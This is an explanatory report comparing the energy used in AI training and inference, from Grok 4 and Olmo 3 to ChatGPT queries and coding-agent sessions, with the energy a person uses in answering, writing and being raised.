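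The explanation lies in post-training. Until about 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, and adding computation to this training improved results at least as much as adding it to pretraining. In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

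OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more high-quality training problems and more experiments, which are slow and expensive on a large model. OpenAI also faced competition, particularly from Anthropic in coding, so it seems to have pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result in August. All of this is Epoch AI's inference, and OpenAI has not published the figures that would confirm it.

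GPT-5's smaller final training run does not necessarily mean that it took less energy to develop. OpenAI's spending on research computing, which includes experiments, was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training computation than GPT-4.5, but no published figure seems to show whether it did.

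### Experiments, failed runs and unreleased models

Final training runs account for less than a quarter of spending on research computing at the companies for which estimates exist. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models.

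The Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax had to disclose their research spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. To estimate how much of it went to final training runs, Denain and Wu converted each released model's estimated training FLOP into chip-hours, assuming that the chips usually ran at 15% to 35% of their top speed, and priced each hour at $1.50 to $3.00. They matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because companies pay for a model's training before they release it. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values from these ranges to measure the uncertainty in the result.

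MiniMax could have spent anything from $5 million to $51 million training a single video model, Hailuo 02. Leaving out its video models lowers the share of MiniMax's research spending that went to final training runs from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This slightly understates the share, because it removes the video models from the final runs but not from total research spending. OpenAI's figure rests on press reports of its finances for one year. The evidence that final runs take a minority of research spending is much stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

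The final run's share of the energy may be a little higher than its share of the money. A rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle, but it uses less electricity when idle, and chips in experiments are idle more often.

OpenAI's own disclosures allow a rough test. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, most likely not counting cooling. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate and ran at full power all year, the equipment used 3.2 TWh in 2024. About a tenth of OpenAI's research spending went to final training runs, including GPT-4.5's. If energy use was proportional to spending, those runs together used less than 320 GWh before cooling, and probably much less, because OpenAI also used some of its capacity to serve users. This upper limit is the same order of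 magnitude as the Grok 4 estimate.

Nobody has published the equivalent share for xAI. If it resembled those of the other three companies, developing Grok 4 took between 1.4 and 3.2 TWh. Attributing all of that energy to Grok 4 is questionable, though, because a failed experiment can prevent a later mistake, and much of what a company learns goes into several models. Part of the development energy is therefore shared by several models, and any rule for dividing it among them is a convention.

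### What the Olmo 3 measurements found

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, develops its Olmo models openly, so measurements can replace some of the assumptions. Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each has a standard version that answers directly and a reasoning version that writes out its working first. Morrison and colleagues recorded each chip's power more than once a second, then multiplied by an estimated 2.09 to account for other hardware and cooling.

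The final runs together used 1.95 GWh. Development used about 8.3 GWh more, and generating artificial training data on a government supercomputer used another 2 GWh, for a total of 12.3 GWh. Counting only the final runs would leave out 84% of the energy.

Development made up 82.2% of the total in chip-hours, without the artificial data, and 80.9% in energy. These numbers are close, which suggests that the shares Denain and Wu calculated from spending may be a reasonable guide to energy as well. The split was similar for Apertus. *Apertus 1.5* gives about 5 GWh for the whole project, so the logged training runs used roughly 22% of it.

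Morrison and colleagues found a development share of only about 50% in earlier work that focused on pretraining. They attribute the increase to the number of stages in modern training, each of which needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the chip-hours for pretraining, but 97.5% for the stage in which the team tested different mixtures of data.

In the study, post-training the reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter model took 98,464 kWh, about 17 times the 5,659 kWh used for the standard version. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The reasoning model's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and writing them took 87% of its post-training energy. The chips that adjusted the model sat idle about three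 quarters of the time, waiting for the next batch of attempts.

The ratio of 17 depends on which training stages are counted. It excludes an earlier stage in which both versions were trained on examples of reasoning, which used about 24,900 kWh. Including that stage for both reduces the ratio to 4. If pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, is also included, the reasoning version used only 6% more energy than the standard one, at 1.61 GWh compared with 1.52 GWh. For this model, reasoning training used more energy than other post-training but much less than pretraining.

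That may not hold at the frontier, where companies have been increasing post-training much faster than pretraining. Olmo 3 is also a small project by frontier standards. Its final runs used about 1/160 of the energy estimated for Grok 4.

### Making the chips and the buildings

No sound public figure exists for the energy used to manufacture the chips in a training run, and chipmakers don't disclose the data needed to calculate it. Morrison and colleagues instead estimated the emissions from manufacturing, spreading each chip's share over four years of use. They attributed 172 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to Olmo 3, or 4% of the project's total. They call the estimate a rough approximation, and it doesn't cover the building.

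Applying their rate of 0.013 kg per chip-hour to Grok 4 gives manufacturing emissions of about 3,200 tonnes, 2% of the emissions Epoch AI calculated from gas power. If that is roughly right, manufacturing matters less than the uncertainty in the chip-hours. But Bahi and colleagues argue that assessments systematically underreport emissions from making hardware, and emissions data can't simply be converted into energy. The table therefore leaves out manufacturing and construction.

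### Training energy by model

| Model and year | Electricity | What the boundary includes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1,287 MWh | final training run | medium; published estimate |
| BLOOM (2022) | 433 MWh | final training run | medium; published estimate |
| LLaMA-65B (2023) | about 500 MWh | training, exact boundary unclear | medium; second-hand figure |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 30 to 50 GWh | training, exact boundary unclear | low; outside estimates |
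| Llama 3.1, largest model (2024) | about 22 GWh | final training run | low; worked back from emissions |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 1 to 4 GWh | final training run | medium; published chip-hours, assumed power |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 310 GWh, perhaps 150 to 500 | final training run, with cooling | low; chip-hours inferred |
| Grok 4 (2025) | perhaps 1.4 to 3.2 TWh | development energy | very low; shares borrowed from other companies |
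| Olmo 3, all versions (2025) | 1.95 GWh | final training runs, with cooling | high; measured chip power |
| Olmo 3, all versions (2025) | 12.3 GWh | development energy, with artificial data | fairly high; power partly estimated |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | 1.1 GWh | logged training runs, without cooling | fairly high; recorded chip-hours |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | about 5 GWh | whole project, without cooling | medium; allocated chip-hours |
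| Frontier models of 2026 | no known estimate | none | none |

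## The energy of one answer from a model and from a person

Altman's "fair" test compares the energy a model and a person each use to answer a question. By that test, he was probably right about ordinary chatbot text. A typical chatbot answer took about 0.3 Wh in 2025. A human brain uses that much in about a minute and a whole body in about 11 seconds, but a person takes much longer to write a page. His claim is wrong for questions that a person can answer from memory in a few seconds. Coding agents carry out long tasks by themselves and can use hundreds of times more energy per request. The claim is unproven for them because nobody seems to have measured how long people would take to do the same work.

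### Published figures for one query

Most estimates for an ordinary text query fall between 0.2 and 0.6 Wh, but one for GPT-5 is about 18 Wh.

| Query | Energy | Method | What the boundary includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | measured on machines serving users | chips, rest of the server, idle machines, cooling |
| Average ChatGPT query, June 2025 | 0.34 Wh | not stated | not stated |
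| GPT-4o, 500-token answer, February 2025 | 0.3 Wh | calculated from model size and chip speed | chips, rest of the server, cooling |
| GPT-4o, 300-token answer, May 2025 | 0.42 Wh | response time × assumed power | chips in use, rest of the server, cooling |
| Free chatbot, 100-word message, July 2026 | 0.6 Wh | outside estimate | running energy and a share of development |
| GPT-5, average answer, 2025 | 18.35 Wh | response time × assumed power | chips in use, rest of the server, cooling |

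Google's figure is the best supported, because it comes from machines that were serving real users. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the energy used per prompt by the company's Gemini assistant. The researchers recorded the power of every machine behind the assistant for a day or longer and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh per prompt, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines kept ready for surges in demand added 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power losses together added another 0.02 Wh. The total of 0.24 Wh leaves out training, the network and the user's own device.

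Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt is the average for one of the several models that serve Gemini users. Google calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. The median therefore does not show how much energy the longest or hardest prompts use.

Altman gave no method for his 0.34 Wh and did not say what it covers. Elsworth and colleagues complain that this makes it impossible to compare with other estimates. Still, outside calculations come out close to it. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) estimates 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in four steps:

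1. GPT-4o probably uses about 100 billion of its parameters for each token, and each parameter takes two arithmetic operations. An answer of 500 tokens, or about 400 words, therefore takes 10¹⁴ operations.
2. An H100 chip at top speed would do that in 0.1 seconds.
3. Chips answering queries reach only about 10% of top speed, so the answer takes one second of a chip's time.
4. With its share of the server and cooling, each chip draws up to 1,500 W, and about 70% of that on average. One second at 1,050 W is 1,050 joules, or 0.3 Wh.

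Nearly all of these inputs are guesses, and Epoch AI chose values that would make the total too high rather than too low. Other reasonable choices give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study published by Microsoft, reaches a similar result for large models running at scale, with a median of 0.31 Wh and the middle half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

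The 0.6 Wh figure from July 2026 doesn't fit Altman's test because Ostrovsky added a share of the energy used to develop the model. Ostrovsky doesn't give the size of that share, so 0.6 Wh is only an upper limit on the energy a free chatbot uses to produce an answer.

The GPT-5 figure comes from the University of Rhode Island's AI lab, which estimated an average of 18.35 Wh per answer and up to 40 Wh for an answer of about 1,000 tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 5 power consumption could be as much as eight times higher*. The lab had described its method a few months earlier in *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers measured how long commercial services took to answer, then multiplied that time by the power they thought the hardware drew. This method puts a short GPT-4o answer at 0.42 Wh, close to the other estimates, but it puts OpenAI's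 reasoning model o3 at 7 Wh for a short answer and 39 Wh for an answer to a long prompt.

These figures go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy of the median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, partly because Google switched to smaller and more efficient models. That implies the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, as much as a brain uses in 24 minutes. If AI had caught up with people in energy efficiency by the time Altman spoke, it had done so recently.

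### Why the estimates differ

Energy measurements of the same model can differ widely depending on the method. Elsworth and colleagues compared two published measurements of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and found a sixfold difference, from about 0.3 to 1.7 Wh per prompt. The result depends on the length of the text, the amount of reasoning, the hardware, the number of users sharing a machine and idle capacity.

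The once-popular estimate of 3 Wh per ChatGPT query is high largely because it assumed long answers. According to Epoch AI, the estimate dates from 2023 and assumed answers of 2,000 tokens, four times as long as Epoch's own generous assumption, and older chips running at full power. Long prompts also take energy to process. Epoch AI estimates 2.5 Wh for a query that includes a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh for one with 200 pages of text.

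Tokens late in a conversation take more energy than early ones because a model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, called the KV cache, and reads the whole cache each time it writes another token. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this from the structure of language models. The formula predicted the energy used by 13 models on H100 chips with an average error of 12%.

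Reasoning makes answers much longer, although users may see only the last few lines. At Epoch AI's rate of 0.3 Wh per 500 tokens, a 10,000-token answer, about as long as the Olmo 3 training attempts that Morrison and colleagues measured, would use 6 Wh, not counting the extra energy for the growing cache. Part of the gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models is therefore probably real. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues found that accuracy rises as a model reasons for longer, but beyond a certain point energy use rises faster.

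The energy used per answer also depends on the chip. Jegham and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o mini used about 20% more energy than the larger GPT-4o on long prompts, apparently because OpenAI ran the smaller model on older chips.

The energy a model uses for one answer may depend most on how many people share the machine. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) explains that to write one token, a chip has to fetch all of the model's parameters from memory, and it spends most of its time waiting for them. The chip can then use those parameters to write the next token for many users at once, which engineers call batching. With 32 users in a batch, each accounts for 1/32 of the energy used to fetch the parameters.

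Olin-Ammentorp expresses this as a formula. If *b* is the number of users in the batch, the energy per token is

*m* + *k*/*b*

where *k* is the energy needed to fetch the parameters and *m* is the energy that each user's own calculation takes. Suppose *k* is 32 times *m*. A user alone on the machine then uses 33*m* per token, but a user in a batch of 32 uses only 2*m*. Beyond that, adding users saves little and makes everyone wait longer.

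Someone who runs a model at home gets none of this saving. Adolf calculates from Apple's measurements of a desktop computer that a 500-token answer from a model with 27 billion parameters takes up to 2 Wh. That is six times Altman's figure, even though the model is probably much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT.

Batching also casts doubt on the 18 Wh estimate for GPT-5. Jegham and colleagues assumed that eight users share each machine, so their formula divides its power by eight. If the lab assumed the same for GPT-5 but the real number was 64, the same response times would give 2.3 Wh. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* concludes that well-known estimates based on unrealistic operating conditions are 4 to 20 times too high. Dividing the GPT-5 figure by those factors gives 0.9 to 4.6 Wh, which is still well above the figures for GPT-4o.

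Idle machines and cooling make a smaller difference, at least at Google. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, they got 0.10 Wh instead of 0.24 Wh. Rhode Island's method leaves out idle machines, which lowers its estimates.

### What a person uses in the same time

A person's energy per answer is power multiplied by time, so everything depends on how much of the person to count.

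| What counts for the person | Power | Time to use 0.34 Wh | Time to use 18.35 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra energy for hard thinking | 1 W | 20 minutes | 18 hours |
| Brain | 20 W | 1 minute | 55 minutes |
| Whole body | 100 W | 12 seconds | 11 minutes |
| A day's food, divided by eight working hours | 290 W | 4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Body, laptop and an assumed share of an office | 500 W | 2 seconds | 2 minutes |

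The 1 W figure is the extra 5% that a brain uses on a demanding task, so it is the right figure for the energy added when a person stops to think. The matching figure for a model would be the energy added by one more query. This is lower than the average energy per query because the servers are already on and fetching the parameters for other users. In the batching formula, the added energy is close to *m*. No AI company seems to have published this figure. Comparing a person's 1 W with a model's average energy would overstate the model's energy use relative to the person's.

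The brain does the thinking, but it can't work without a heart and lungs, just as an AI chip can't work without a server and cooling, so the comparison should be between the brain and the chips or between the whole body and the data centre. Google's chips alone used 0.14 Wh per prompt, which a brain uses in 25 seconds. The whole system used 0.24 Wh, which a body uses in 9 seconds. The whole body suits Altman's test better, since he had just talked about "all of the food you eat".

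Someone who works eight hours a day still needs food for all 24, and dividing the energy in that food by the working hours gives about 290 W. Google's figure includes idle machines, which is a reason to count a worker's idle hours too. The objection is that companies keep spare servers only to answer queries, whereas people sleep and see their friends for reasons besides work.

Counting the workplace greatly increases the energy attributed to a person's answer. The table includes 50 W for a laptop and an assumed 350 W for a share of the lighting, heating and cooling. But the person who asks a chatbot also sits at a computer, often in the same office. One minute of typing and reading on a 50 W laptop takes 0.83 Wh, more than twice Altman's figure for the query. When the equipment is counted on both sides, the difference comes from how long a person spends at the desk with each method.

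Converting food and electricity to primary energy lowers the model's energy use relative to a person's by a factor of 2.4 to 4.4. Assuming each unit of food takes five to ten units of fuel to produce, the person's figure rises by a factor of 6 to 11, while the figure for a model running on gas power rises by a factor of only 2.5. The cases below compare food with electricity directly, without this conversion.

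### Energy per word

The most direct published comparison is of energy per word. In a review, Olin-Ammentorp divided the brain's 20 W by a typical conversational speed of about 200 words a minute to get 6 joules per word. For language models, the review used a public benchmark of 12 models on modern data-centre chips and assumed two tokens per word. The models used distinctly less energy per word than people.

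Both figures in this comparison are too low, but the result holds when they are corrected. The human figure counts only the brain, although Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body when estimating the energy of learning. Counting the whole body here would raise the figure from 6 joules to 30. The benchmark measures only the AI chips, and Google's figures suggest multiplying by about 1.7 to include everything else. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, which already includes the rest of the data centre, is just under 3 joules per word.

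The comparison depends on batching, though. On Adolf's desktop computer, the same 400 words would take up to 19 joules per word, three times what a person's brain uses while speaking but less than what the whole body uses.

Energy per word is also a questionable measure. It favours whoever uses more words, and chatbots can use 300 words to answer something a colleague would answer in ten. An answer that takes 0.34 Wh has to be about 200 words long to match the energy per word of a speaking person's brain, or about 40 words to match that of the whole body. On the other hand, people produce words fastest in conversation, and hardly anyone writes a report at 200 words a minute.

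The brain still seems to use less energy per basic operation than most AI chips. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a brain performs between 3.5 trillion and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey performed fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, though some that use low-precision numbers matched or exceeded that figure. The comparison counts a signal crossing a synapse as a single multiplication, which the review describes as a drastic simplification.

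An older and better-known comparison measured carbon emissions instead of energy. Tomlinson and colleagues argued in Scientific Reports in 2024 that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person when producing a page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less when producing an illustration. They assigned the writer or illustrator a share of average national emissions for the time the work took. That share includes driving, heating and many other emissions that are unrelated to the task and would continue if the person stopped doing it. Including these emissions explains a large part of the ratio. Jegham and colleagues also state that language models use significantly less energy per task than human labour, but they cite earlier work for this and did not test it.

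### A factual question

Suppose someone asks a colleague for the boiling point of ethanol, and the colleague knows it. Remembering and saying it takes perhaps five seconds, during which the colleague's whole body uses 0.14 Wh, including 0.03 Wh for the brain. The median Gemini prompt uses 0.24 Wh, which is more than the colleague uses by either measure, though the difference is much larger if only the brain is counted.

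A very small model might use as little energy as the colleague, since a short answer takes less energy than an average one. Jegham and colleagues estimate that a 300-token answer from GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest OpenAI model they tested, takes 0.10 Wh. A reasoning model would use much more. They estimate that a short answer from o3 takes 7 Wh, as much energy as the colleague's body uses in more than four minutes.

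The result reverses if the colleague has to look the answer up. In five minutes of searching, the colleague's body and laptop use 12.5 Wh, about 40 times as much as a chatbot's answer. If the user spends two minutes checking the chatbot's answer against a reliable source, the check adds 5 Wh and accounts for most of the energy on the chatbot's side. The colleague's search then uses only a little over twice as much energy as the chatbot's answer and the check combined.

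The claim that AI has "caught up" therefore holds for ordinary questions that would otherwise take a person minutes of searching, but not for facts the person already knows.

### A page of text

Epoch AI estimates that a GPT-4o-class chatbot uses about 0.3 Wh to write a 500-token answer, which is roughly a 400-word page. Assuming a person takes an hour to write the same page, their brain uses 20 Wh and their whole body uses 100 Wh, or 150 Wh with a laptop. Even someone who could dictate the page in two minutes without stopping to think would use 0.7 Wh in the brain alone.

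The ratio of 500 to 1 between the person with a laptop and the chatbot is misleading, because somebody has to write the prompt, read the draft and correct it. The total for an AI-assisted page is

(number of attempts × energy per attempt) + (time the person spends × the person's power)

Three chatbot drafts at 0.3 Wh each and 15 minutes of a person's time at 150 W use 0.9 + 37.5 Wh, or about 38 Wh. That is about a quarter of the 150 Wh needed without AI. The person still accounts for nearly all of it, so making the chatbot more efficient would hardly change the total.

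Wrong answers add to energy use mainly through the time people spend on them. If half of a chatbot's drafts are unusable, a user needs two attempts on average, and the extra attempt uses only 0.3 Wh. At 150 W, a person who reads a bad draft for five minutes before rejecting it uses 12.5 Wh. At the same rate, using AI for three ordinary drafts saves energy if it saves the person more than about 22 seconds.

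In this example, a person needs an hour to write a page but only 15 minutes to check one drafted by AI. At the University of Rhode Island's estimate of 18.35 Wh per GPT-5 response, three drafts use 55 Wh and must save the person 22 minutes to break even. They save 45, so the page takes 93 Wh with AI, including the checking, against 150 Wh without it. The person uses less energy only if we combine that high estimate with counting the brain's energy alone, which gives 20 Wh for the person and 60 Wh with AI. For a page like this, AI had caught up by 2025 under almost any reasonable accounting, but it saves no energy if checking and rewriting take as long as writing from scratch.

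### A long agent task

An agent plans a task, runs programs, reads the results and decides what to do next, calling the model again at each step. The best public account of how much energy this takes is The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather. It uses his own logs from eight weeks of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from late May to late July 2026. He typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens.

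Hausfather estimates that this used about 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. That comes to about 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times the energy of a median chatbot prompt. His median session used about 600 Wh.

Almost none of it went into text that he read. Only about 0.4% of the tokens were the model's output, and 96% were earlier material that the agent reread at each step. The average call involved about 230,000 tokens. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues put the median prompt length at 68,000 tokens for agents and about 1,000 or less for ordinary use. They calculate that the longer prompt multiplies the energy of a single request by 13, or by 4.8 if the results of earlier reading are stored instead of recalculated. An agent also makes many such requests for every prompt a person types.

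The token counts are exact, but the energy per token is an estimate because Anthropic hasn't published it. Hausfather tried three published conversion methods in The Climate Brink. The central estimate assumes that rereading a stored token takes 10% of the energy of processing a new one, because Anthropic charges 10% of the price. Prices needn't follow energy that closely, and Hausfather also tried 1% and 25%.

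Other estimates vary widely, partly because people use agents for very different work:

- Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, converted the tokens in his own Claude Code logs into energy using Epoch AI's work on ordinary queries. The Climate Brink gives his result as 41 Wh for a median session of 592,000 tokens.
- The same article quotes a calculator by the writer Andy Masley that gives about 459 Wh for a session of only 100,000 tokens. That is more than 60 times as much per token, possibly because the two count different mixtures of new, stored and written tokens.
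- It also quotes the climate software company Watershed, which estimates 50 to 500 Wh for a task with 5 to 50 calls to a frontier model.
- Willison (2026) reports that Couch put his own daily use at the equivalent of 4,400 typical queries. At 0.3 Wh each, that is about 1.3 kWh.

Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* bases its estimates on hardware measurements instead of prices. The group measured the energy use of open models on known machines in more than 2,400 test runs, then matched each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it, though this match is still a guess. It applies the energy per token to typical chat and coding-agent sessions, with lengths taken from records of real use. By default, the group assumes that cooling and power losses add 45% to the electricity used by the equipment, whereas Google reports 9% for its own data centres. It also gives every model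 the same number of tokens, so the comparison doesn't count the extra energy used by a model that needs more of them to finish the job.

Altman's claim depends on how much human work a session replaces. A person and a laptop, drawing 150 W together, use 600 Wh in four hours. Hausfather's range for that session, 250 to 1,200 Wh, is what they would use in 1.7 to 8 hours. To use no more energy than he would by working alone, his median session has to save him about four hours, after subtracting the time he spends giving instructions and checking. Couch's 41 Wh session has to save only 16 minutes.

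Over the eight weeks, Hausfather's agents used 170 kWh, as much energy as three or four people would use working full time at laptops. That averages 3.0 kWh a day, more than the 2.3 kWh in a person's daily food. The logs don't show whether the agents did the work of three or four extra people, because they record tokens and not how long he would have needed without the agents. The agents might have done that much, since he sometimes had several analysing large datasets at once. But he also used them to make games with his daughter, and work that nobody would otherwise have done saves no human energy.

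Checking the model's work takes time here too. While helping with the article, Claude double-counted Hausfather's token use because the relevant files were stored twice. He noticed only because the numbers seemed too high. An unnoticed error may lead to hours of wasted work later, which none of these estimates includes.

"Caught up" is therefore plausible for short agent sessions that save an hour or more, but unproven for heavy use like Hausfather's. To settle the question, researchers would have to give the same tasks to people and agents, record the energy and time each used, and count only work that meets the same standard. They would also need the energy per token of the 2026 frontier models, which outsiders can still only guess. There is even less evidence on image and video generation, which Jegham and colleagues expect to take more energy than text but left for future work.

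## One upbringing against one training run, in total and per answer

The final training run of Grok 4 used about as much energy as 18,000 people get from food by the age of 20. But a model, unlike a person, can be copied and used to answer billions of questions. Training a model therefore usually takes less energy per unit of work than raising a person, provided that many people use the model and enough of its answers save them time.

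### The totals

The 310 GWh (310,000 MWh) used to train Grok 4 is about 18,000 times the 17 MWh of food in an upbringing. The table makes the same comparison for other models, and for an American's 20-year share of national energy use, about 1,620 MWh on Epoch AI's figures.

| Training | Electricity | Upbringings, food alone | Upbringings, US energy per head | US energy per head, with power-plant fuel counted for the model |
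|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1,287 MWh | 76 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Olmo 3, whole project | 12.3 GWh | 720 | 8 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | about 50 GWh | 2,900 | 31 | 77 |
| Grok 4, final run | about 310 GWh | 18,000 | 190 | 480 |
| Grok 4, development energy | perhaps 1.4 to 3.2 TWh | 82,000 to 190,000 | 860 to 2,000 | 2,200 to 4,900 |

The last column converts the model's electricity to primary energy at an assumed 40% efficiency, to make it comparable with energy use per person. Grok 4's training rises from 190 American upbringings to 480 when the 775 GWh of gas burned to generate its electricity is counted. GPT-3's training took less electricity than the energy used in one American upbringing, but the fuel needed to generate that electricity equals about two upbringings.

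The right conversion depends on the power supply. American statisticians count wind power as the electricity generated, with no conversion loss added, so the figure for a run powered entirely by wind farms would stay at about 190.

The comparison can also count fuel on both sides. Including the energy used to grow, process and cook the food raises an upbringing to between 100 and 185 MWh, and the gas burned for Grok 4's training then equals 4,200 to 7,800 upbringings. The uncertainty in Grok 4's electricity use matters less than these choices about what to count. At 150 to 500 GWh, the final run equals the food energy of 8,800 to 29,000 upbringings.

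*Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) gives a much larger ratio, estimating that training a language model takes a million times as much energy as a brain uses, even allowing for the difference in training time. That is fair when comparing one day of training with one day of a brain's energy use. If Grok 4's run took 100 days, it averaged 129 MW, more than six million times a brain's 20 W. But a million is too high over the full training periods. A brain uses about 3.5 MWh in 20 years, so Grok 4's run used about 90,000 times as much, and a 1 GWh run would use about 290 times as much.

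Olin-Ammentorp estimated that training a model with about 10 billion parameters takes as much energy as 25 years of human life. At 100 W for the whole body, those 25 years come to 22 MWh, which seems low for training a current model of that size. According to Morrison and colleagues, training the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, took 315 MWh before its standard and reasoning versions diverged, or 14 times as much.

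An older Arabic model called Noor fits better. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* calculates that the model would have to generate 3 billion tokens, at 26 joules each, to use as much energy as its training did. That implies about 22 MWh for training. Training energy depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

### Two slips that reverse the result

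An article on the news site OfficeChai puts GPT-4's training at 50,000 kWh and a human upbringing at hundreds of thousands of kWh, so the human appears to use more energy. The usual estimate for GPT-4's training, which the blog Astral Codex Ten also uses, is about 50 GWh, or 50 million kWh, a thousand times OfficeChai's figure. Writing megawatt-hours instead of gigawatt-hours would produce that difference.

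The figure for an upbringing is too high if it counts only food. A person eats about 17,000 kWh of food by the age of 20, so even 200,000 kWh would be about 12 times too high. Hundreds of thousands of kWh could be right if the figure includes some of the energy used by farms, homes and transport, but the figure for GPT-4 would still be wrong.

Taking 200,000 kWh as the low end of "hundreds of thousands", the two slips combine like this:

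| | Upbringing at 17,000 kWh | Upbringing at 200,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 at 50 million kWh | training equals 2,900 upbringings | training equals 250 upbringings |
| GPT-4 at 50,000 kWh | training equals 3 upbringings | training equals a quarter of an upbringing |

Neither error alone would reverse the result, but together they make a training run that used thousands of times as much energy as an upbringing appear to use a quarter as much.

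### Copying

Even with the right figures, comparing one upbringing with one training run may be wrong, because the two lead to different amounts of work. If 18,000 people each work 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, they supply about 1.5 billion hours. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If each answer replaced ten minutes of somebody's work, ChatGPT would match those 18,000 careers in three and a half days. Many answers replace no work, but even if the average were only six seconds, ChatGPT would match them within a year.

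The reason is that a trained model can be copied. Epoch AI calls this property "train-once-deploy-many". Companies commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of GPUs, but each running copy needs only a few dozen. Another copy requires more chips and electricity but no more training, whereas another engineer requires another 20 years of food. Experienced engineers can teach younger ones to avoid some mistakes, but the younger ones still need an upbringing.

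Copying also helps explain why the totals differ so much. No company would use 310 GWh to train a model that did a single person's job, but a trained model can be copied, which, as Epoch AI points out, justifies spending far more on training it than anyone could spend on training one person.

People's work can be copied too. If a textbook teaches a million students, each student's share of the energy used in the author's upbringing is only 17 Wh. The model's advantage is largest for work made to order, such as answering a question about a particular contract, because a human expert has to spend time on each case.

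### Energy per answer with training included

An amortised share brings the totals and the running energy together:

energy per answer = running energy + one-off energy ÷ number of answers

A person's upbringing can be spread over hours of work instead of answers. Dividing 17 MWh by 80,000 working hours gives about 210 Wh an hour, setting aside the objection that a life is worth more than its working hours. The body uses another 100 Wh each hour, for a total of about 310 Wh. A ten-minute task therefore takes 52 Wh, including 35 Wh from the upbringing. The upbringing adds more per hour when training is longer or the career is shorter. For a surgeon who trains until 28 and then works 64,000 hours, it adds about 400 Wh an hour.

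Suppose Grok 4 answered 2.5 billion queries a day for a year, or about 912 billion in total. Dividing its 310 GWh of training energy among those answers gives 0.34 Wh each. Altman's figure for the energy used to run a ChatGPT query happens to be the same, so adding it brings the total to 0.68 Wh per answer, about 1/77 of the energy for ten minutes of a person's work.

The calculation combines xAI's training run with OpenAI's traffic because neither company seems to have published both numbers. OpenAI also divides its traffic among several models, but that traffic has probably grown since mid-2025. CTV News reports that OpenAI now has more than 1 billion active users, compared with about 700 million weekly users then, and OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

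In theory, training and running a popular model should take roughly equal amounts of energy. According to Epoch AI, developers can often trade one for the other, for example by training a small model for longer so that it performs as well as a large one. Its earlier work suggests, with substantial uncertainty, that using ten times as much computation in training can cut the computation needed for running about tenfold, within limits. The product of the two then stays constant for a given amount and quality of work, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. If training takes 1 unit and running takes 4, doubling the training halves the running, and the total falls from 5 to 4. A company that minimized its total computation would therefore use about as much for training as for running, and including the final training run would about double the energy per answer.

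Company spending gives some evidence that the one-off part, training, is large. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training. Even if all the rest went to running its models, training cost about three quarters as much as running them. Money is only a rough guide to energy, but an energy figure that leaves out training may miss nearly half of the total.

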